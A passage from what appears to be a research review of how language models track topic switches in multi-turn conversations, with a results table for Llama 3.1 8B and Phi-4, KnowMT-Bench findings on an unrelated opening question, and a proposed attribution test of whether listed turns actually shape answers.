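| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.622 | 88.2% | 0.548 | 94.5% |
| Phi-4 | 0.367 | 0.2% | 0.486 | 24.8% |

Llama often listed old turns as relevant even when it had correctly reported a switch. On TopiOCQA, Phi-4 rarely listed old turns at a switch but was poor at telling switches from continuations. Most models were worse at detecting switches that came later in the conversation. Adding a phrase that announced the new topic helped, and raised Llama's F1 on MSC from 0.548 to 0.774.

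All ten models date from 2024 or 2025, so current models may do much better. The joins between conversations are also more abrupt than most changes of subject in CoQA, where both topics come from the same passage.

An old topic can also affect later answers. In KnowMT-Bench, Chen and colleagues put an unrelated question at the start of each conversation with Qwen2.5-7B. The score for correct facts in the final answer rose from 17.68% to 20.48%, but the score for false claims rose too, from 3.82% to 4.81%. They suggest that the unrelated question made the model less cautious. In a separate test with GPT-4o, false statements about the current subject in the previous turn did much more harm than true or false statements about another subject.

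Sinha and colleagues tested only what the models reported, and a model may list a turn as relevant without using it in the answer. A researcher could check this with attribution, by removing the old turns the model listed at each topic switch and measuring how far the probability of its answer falls. If the probability hardly fell for Llama, its high carry-over rate would be a fault in how it describes the conversation. A large fall would mean that the old topic was influencing the answer, and a map of the differences between turns should then show the old sentences keeping their scores after the subject has changed.
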